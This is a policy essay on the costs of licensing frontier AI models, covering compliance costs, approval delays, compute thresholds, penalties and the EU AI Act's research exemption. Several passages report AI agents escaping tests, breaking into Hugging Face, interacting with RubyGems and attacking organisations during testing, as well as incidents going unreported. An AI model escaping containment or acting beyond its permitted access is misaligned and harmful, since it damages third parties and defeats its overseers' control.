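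Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for California's frontier law, SB 53. A fiscal analysis by the California Legislature lists costs to the state, such as enforcing protections for whistleblowers. The law should be cheaper to follow than SB 1047, the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, lawmakers left out the annual outside audits and pre-training safety procedures that SB 1047 would have required.

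Official estimates can also be badly wrong. The Biden administration proposed quarterly reports on large models and computing clusters, which it expected to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups said this was far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart also cites a government audit of paperwork estimates, which found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high. But at $100 an hour, even ten times the official estimate would cost each company only about $333,000 a year.

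### Delay, uncertainty and lost features

Suppose a new model would add $1 billion of revenue a quarter, or about $11 million a day. A 30-day wait for a licence would cost the developer about $330 million in revenue, roughly 200 times the highest compliance estimate in the table. The developer would gain from paying a $10 million licence fee if the regulator used the money to hire reviewers who finished a day sooner, because the fee is less than one day's added revenue.

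The developer would lose less profit than revenue. If half the revenue goes on running the model, the lost profit is about $165 million, and some customers will keep paying for older models in the meantime, which reduces the loss. The loss could be larger if customers sign long contracts with a rival while they wait. Similarly, American satellite manufacturers reported losing far more from slow processing under export controls than they spent on compliance.

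A regulator can do the same amount of work and still shorten the wait by starting earlier. It could test unfinished versions of a model during training, which would leave less to do at the end. A developer could also apply for permission to train while its chips were still in use for the previous model, and might then lose no time.

A delay costs a developer more when its length is uncertain. Suppose two regulators each take 30 days on average, but one always takes 30 days while the other approves four in five applications in 10 days and holds one in five for 110. Developers would probably prefer the first, because they could reserve servers and promise customers a date.

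American developers complained about this kind of uncertainty in June 2026. A trade group's policy chief wanted a formal process instead of one-off licences, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the government's approach "vibes-based" and said it had almost stopped new releases. By July, officials were also approving which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted-access programmes, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), but the White House called participation voluntary. Mark and Scher recommend that regulators clearly define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

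A restriction that removes features reduces revenue for as long as it lasts. The filter that Anthropic added to bring back Fable 5 also blocked some harmless programming requests. If a similar filter reduced the hypothetical model's revenue by 8%, the developer would lose about $320 million in a year, almost as much as it would lose from the 30-day wait.

### The same rule for a laboratory, a start-up and a university

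The next table applies one rule to three imaginary developers. Each spends $1.5 million on compliance and waits 90 days for an answer.

| | Large laboratory | Start-up | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | $20 billion in yearly revenue | $30 million in capital | $5 million grant over three years |
| Compliance cost as a share of resources | Less than 0.01% | 5% | 30% |
| Effect of the wait | $1 billion less revenue, or 5% of the yearly total | $6 million spent on salaries and rent, or 20% of its capital | One twelfth of the grant period gone |

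The laboratory loses the most money but can keep selling its older models. The start-up may have no other product and could run out of cash before the regulator decides. The university group has no compliance department, and its students may graduate before the project can begin.

*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) simulated the effect of tripling fixed compliance costs for two hypothetical companies. Total compliance costs rose from 15% to 35% of revenue for the smaller company, but only from 6% to 8% for the other, which had ten times the revenue.

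Most start-ups would not need a frontier licence, because they build products on other companies' models, but they may face other AI rules. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate by Germany's statistics office that a "high-risk" system under the Act would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year afterwards. Confusing these costs with those of a frontier licence can make the licence look much more harmful to small companies than it would be.

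Universities are also unlikely to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, which would take about $960 million of chips. New York's law exempts accredited universities doing academic research, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, and with such a high threshold this leaves very little training outside the law. If the threshold were much lower, a company could try to avoid the law by paying a university to do the training.

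### Licensing release and the EU's research exemption

A licence for release is easy to enforce because a company cannot sell a model to the public in secret. But it lets the company use the model internally while it waits for approval, or indefinitely if it never applies. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic also made substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing it. If a company uses an unreleased model to help build the next one, a release licence may delay sales without slowing development.

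Europe is now arguing over how far its rules cover unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that a model OpenAI used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had attacked three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained to The Next Web that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog".

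The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it would be a stretch to treat a model's escape during a test as putting it into service.

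A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the European market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the Commission compares such a model to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But the official also said the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". On that view, the Commission would not enforce it against a dangerous model that stayed inside the company.

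The Commission has also claimed more broadly, in a statement to Tech Policy Press, that a provider's safety duties run from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. These duties make sense for a model the company intends to sell, but they do not settle what happens if it never does.

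Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, argues that the Act can also cover many internal models. Companies usually build such a model into a larger system and give it tools and permissions. Apollo Research reads one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, as treating a model in such a system as already "placed on the market". Pistillo examines the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

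The Act's wording supports Scannell's case on ordinary testing. His case is weaker for a model that employees use every day, because a company could otherwise avoid the Act by calling all internal work a test. The courts may have to decide. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission says it has so far only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and is assessing their replies.

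A government could avoid this dispute by explicitly covering internal use in the law. Pistillo notes that California already requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This requirement is not a licence, and it is too new for us to know whether companies are following it.

A training licence would cover internal models even earlier, but it would give developers a reason to train abroad or leave a training run undeclared. The regulator would also have to judge a model that does not exist yet. Smith favours requirements at several stages, partly because a rival country could steal a model before its release. Each added stage closes a gap but may cause another delay.

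### Thresholds and tiers

A low threshold covers more of the dangerous projects but also catches small developers. New York's original law counted a model as a frontier model if its developer spent more than $5 million distilling it from another model. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law applied to "large developers" that had also spent more than $100 million in total. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) therefore seems to be wrong in warning that a start-up with $30 million in capital would have to follow the whole law.

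New York has since dropped those spending tests. Its amended law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts heavier duties on a second tier, those with revenue of at least $500 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California and the EU also use two tiers.

Tiers spare small companies the heaviest duties, but a revenue test can miss a well-funded developer that has little or no revenue. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could train a frontier model, use it only internally and stay in the lower tier. A test based on spending, such as the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would put it in a higher tier.

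If a licence is required only above a high compute threshold, a developer can avoid needing one by training just below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that the AI Act may technically allow but that defeats its purpose. Training a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid a threshold of 10^26 would be a simple example.

The longer a licence takes, the more reason a developer has to shrink its model to stay under the threshold. Suppose better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier examples. Thirty days of progress is then worth about 9% more compute (3^(30/365) = 1.09). A developer facing a 30-day wait therefore has a reason to shrink its model if it had planned to exceed the threshold by up to 9%. With a six-month wait, that figure rises to 73%. Quick licensing should lead few developers to shrink their models, though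 nobody seems to have measured this under the existing thresholds.

Lawmakers can at least stop developers from dividing one model's training into several smaller runs. New York and California count compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### Penalties and disclosure

To deter a developer from breaking the law, a fine has to be large compared with the revenue the developer would lose by waiting. New York now caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The hypothetical model earns that in a little over two hours. Such a fine may be enough to make companies file reports, but it would not make them wait 30 days for permission.

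The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. If that company could gain $330 million by skipping the wait, the fine would deter it only if the chance of paying it were above 22% (330 / 1,500). Regulators can easily achieve that chance for a public release, but not necessarily for an undeclared training run or internal use.

Heavier penalties can also discourage companies from reporting their own violations. Suppose a developer has broken a rule that carries a $100 million fine, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. Keeping quiet would cost the developer $20 million on average, so it will come forward only if the penalty for doing so is lower than that. If lawmakers double the fine, even for developers that report themselves, keeping quiet would cost $40 million on average and coming forward would cost $200 million. The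 larger fine deters violations more strongly, but it also gives a developer that has already committed one a stronger reason to hide it.

There is little direct evidence that this happens in AI. EU officials have admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software library service, according to Soares. But the AI Office could not impose fines until August, so fear of an immediate fine is a poor explanation for the missing report. Independent experts advising the Commission have warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

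A safe harbour for late registration would let a developer report an undeclared project and pay a reduced penalty or none. Developers might wait to report until they expected the regulator to find them. To discourage this, the regulator could end the offer once an investigation began and raise the penalty for each month of delay.

Existing laws offer something like a safe harbour only when they first take effect. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but enforcement began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York has delayed enforcement until January 2027. A permanent safe harbour for frontier projects remains untested.

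### Making it cheaper to stay licensed

Canadian cannabis buyers moved to legal sellers as those sellers became easier to reach and stocked more products. A regulator could similarly make licensed AI development more convenient. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator, and Mark and Scher warn that normal administrative procedure could be too slow for AI.

A fixed deadline limits the delay, but the law must specify what happens when the regulator misses it. Under the three-day rule for American gun dealers, the sale can go ahead if the check isn't finished in time, which lets some people buy guns who would have failed it. The same rule for AI would encourage developers to submit long, confusing applications and hope that the regulator ran out of time. If the regulator could pause the deadline to ask for more information, officials might do so whenever they needed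 more time.

Companies may also accept more paperwork if it makes the law more predictable. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to show they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta still has to follow the Act. The signatures are good evidence that most large developers will accept detailed commitments, but signing did not require any of them to delay a model.

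Under supervised access, a developer or public laboratory would let approved researchers study a frontier model on monitored servers. This could help researchers who cannot afford a licence or a large cluster. Some might share or resell their accounts, as resellers in China do with Claude, and those who needed to change a model's weights might still prefer an open model. Whether supervised access would keep researchers away from unlicensed models is conjecture.

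For a start-up selling in several countries, mutual recognition of licences would save repeated tests.

### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

Smith warns that overly broad or complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection in 2023. A large company has lawyers, access to officials, and older products that earn money while it waits for a licence. A new company may have none of these. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage judged the code's heaviest requirements mostly feasible for big companies, though he had reservations.

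But the cost of training had already limited frontier AI to very few companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. An extra $1.5 million for testing will not deter a company that can raise $1 billion for a training run. The objection is therefore much stronger against a low threshold or a long, unpredictable review than against the paperwork itself.

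Some supporters of licensing think having few developers is an advantage because a regulator can supervise each one more closely. A regulator with 40 inspectors could assign five to each of eight companies, but if there were 80 companies, each inspector would have to cover two. A small group of companies would also be easier to find, and each would have a valuable business to lose if it broke the rules.

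Concentration can also weaken supervision. If the government depends on one company's model, it may hesitate to suspend that company's licence. Customers with only a few licensed suppliers may also face higher prices, which makes unlicensed models more attractive. A regulator can limit both problems by requiring licences only above a high threshold, reviewing newcomers as quickly as established companies and charging small developers less. Review speed matters because lower fees alone would do little for a start-up running out of money while it waits.
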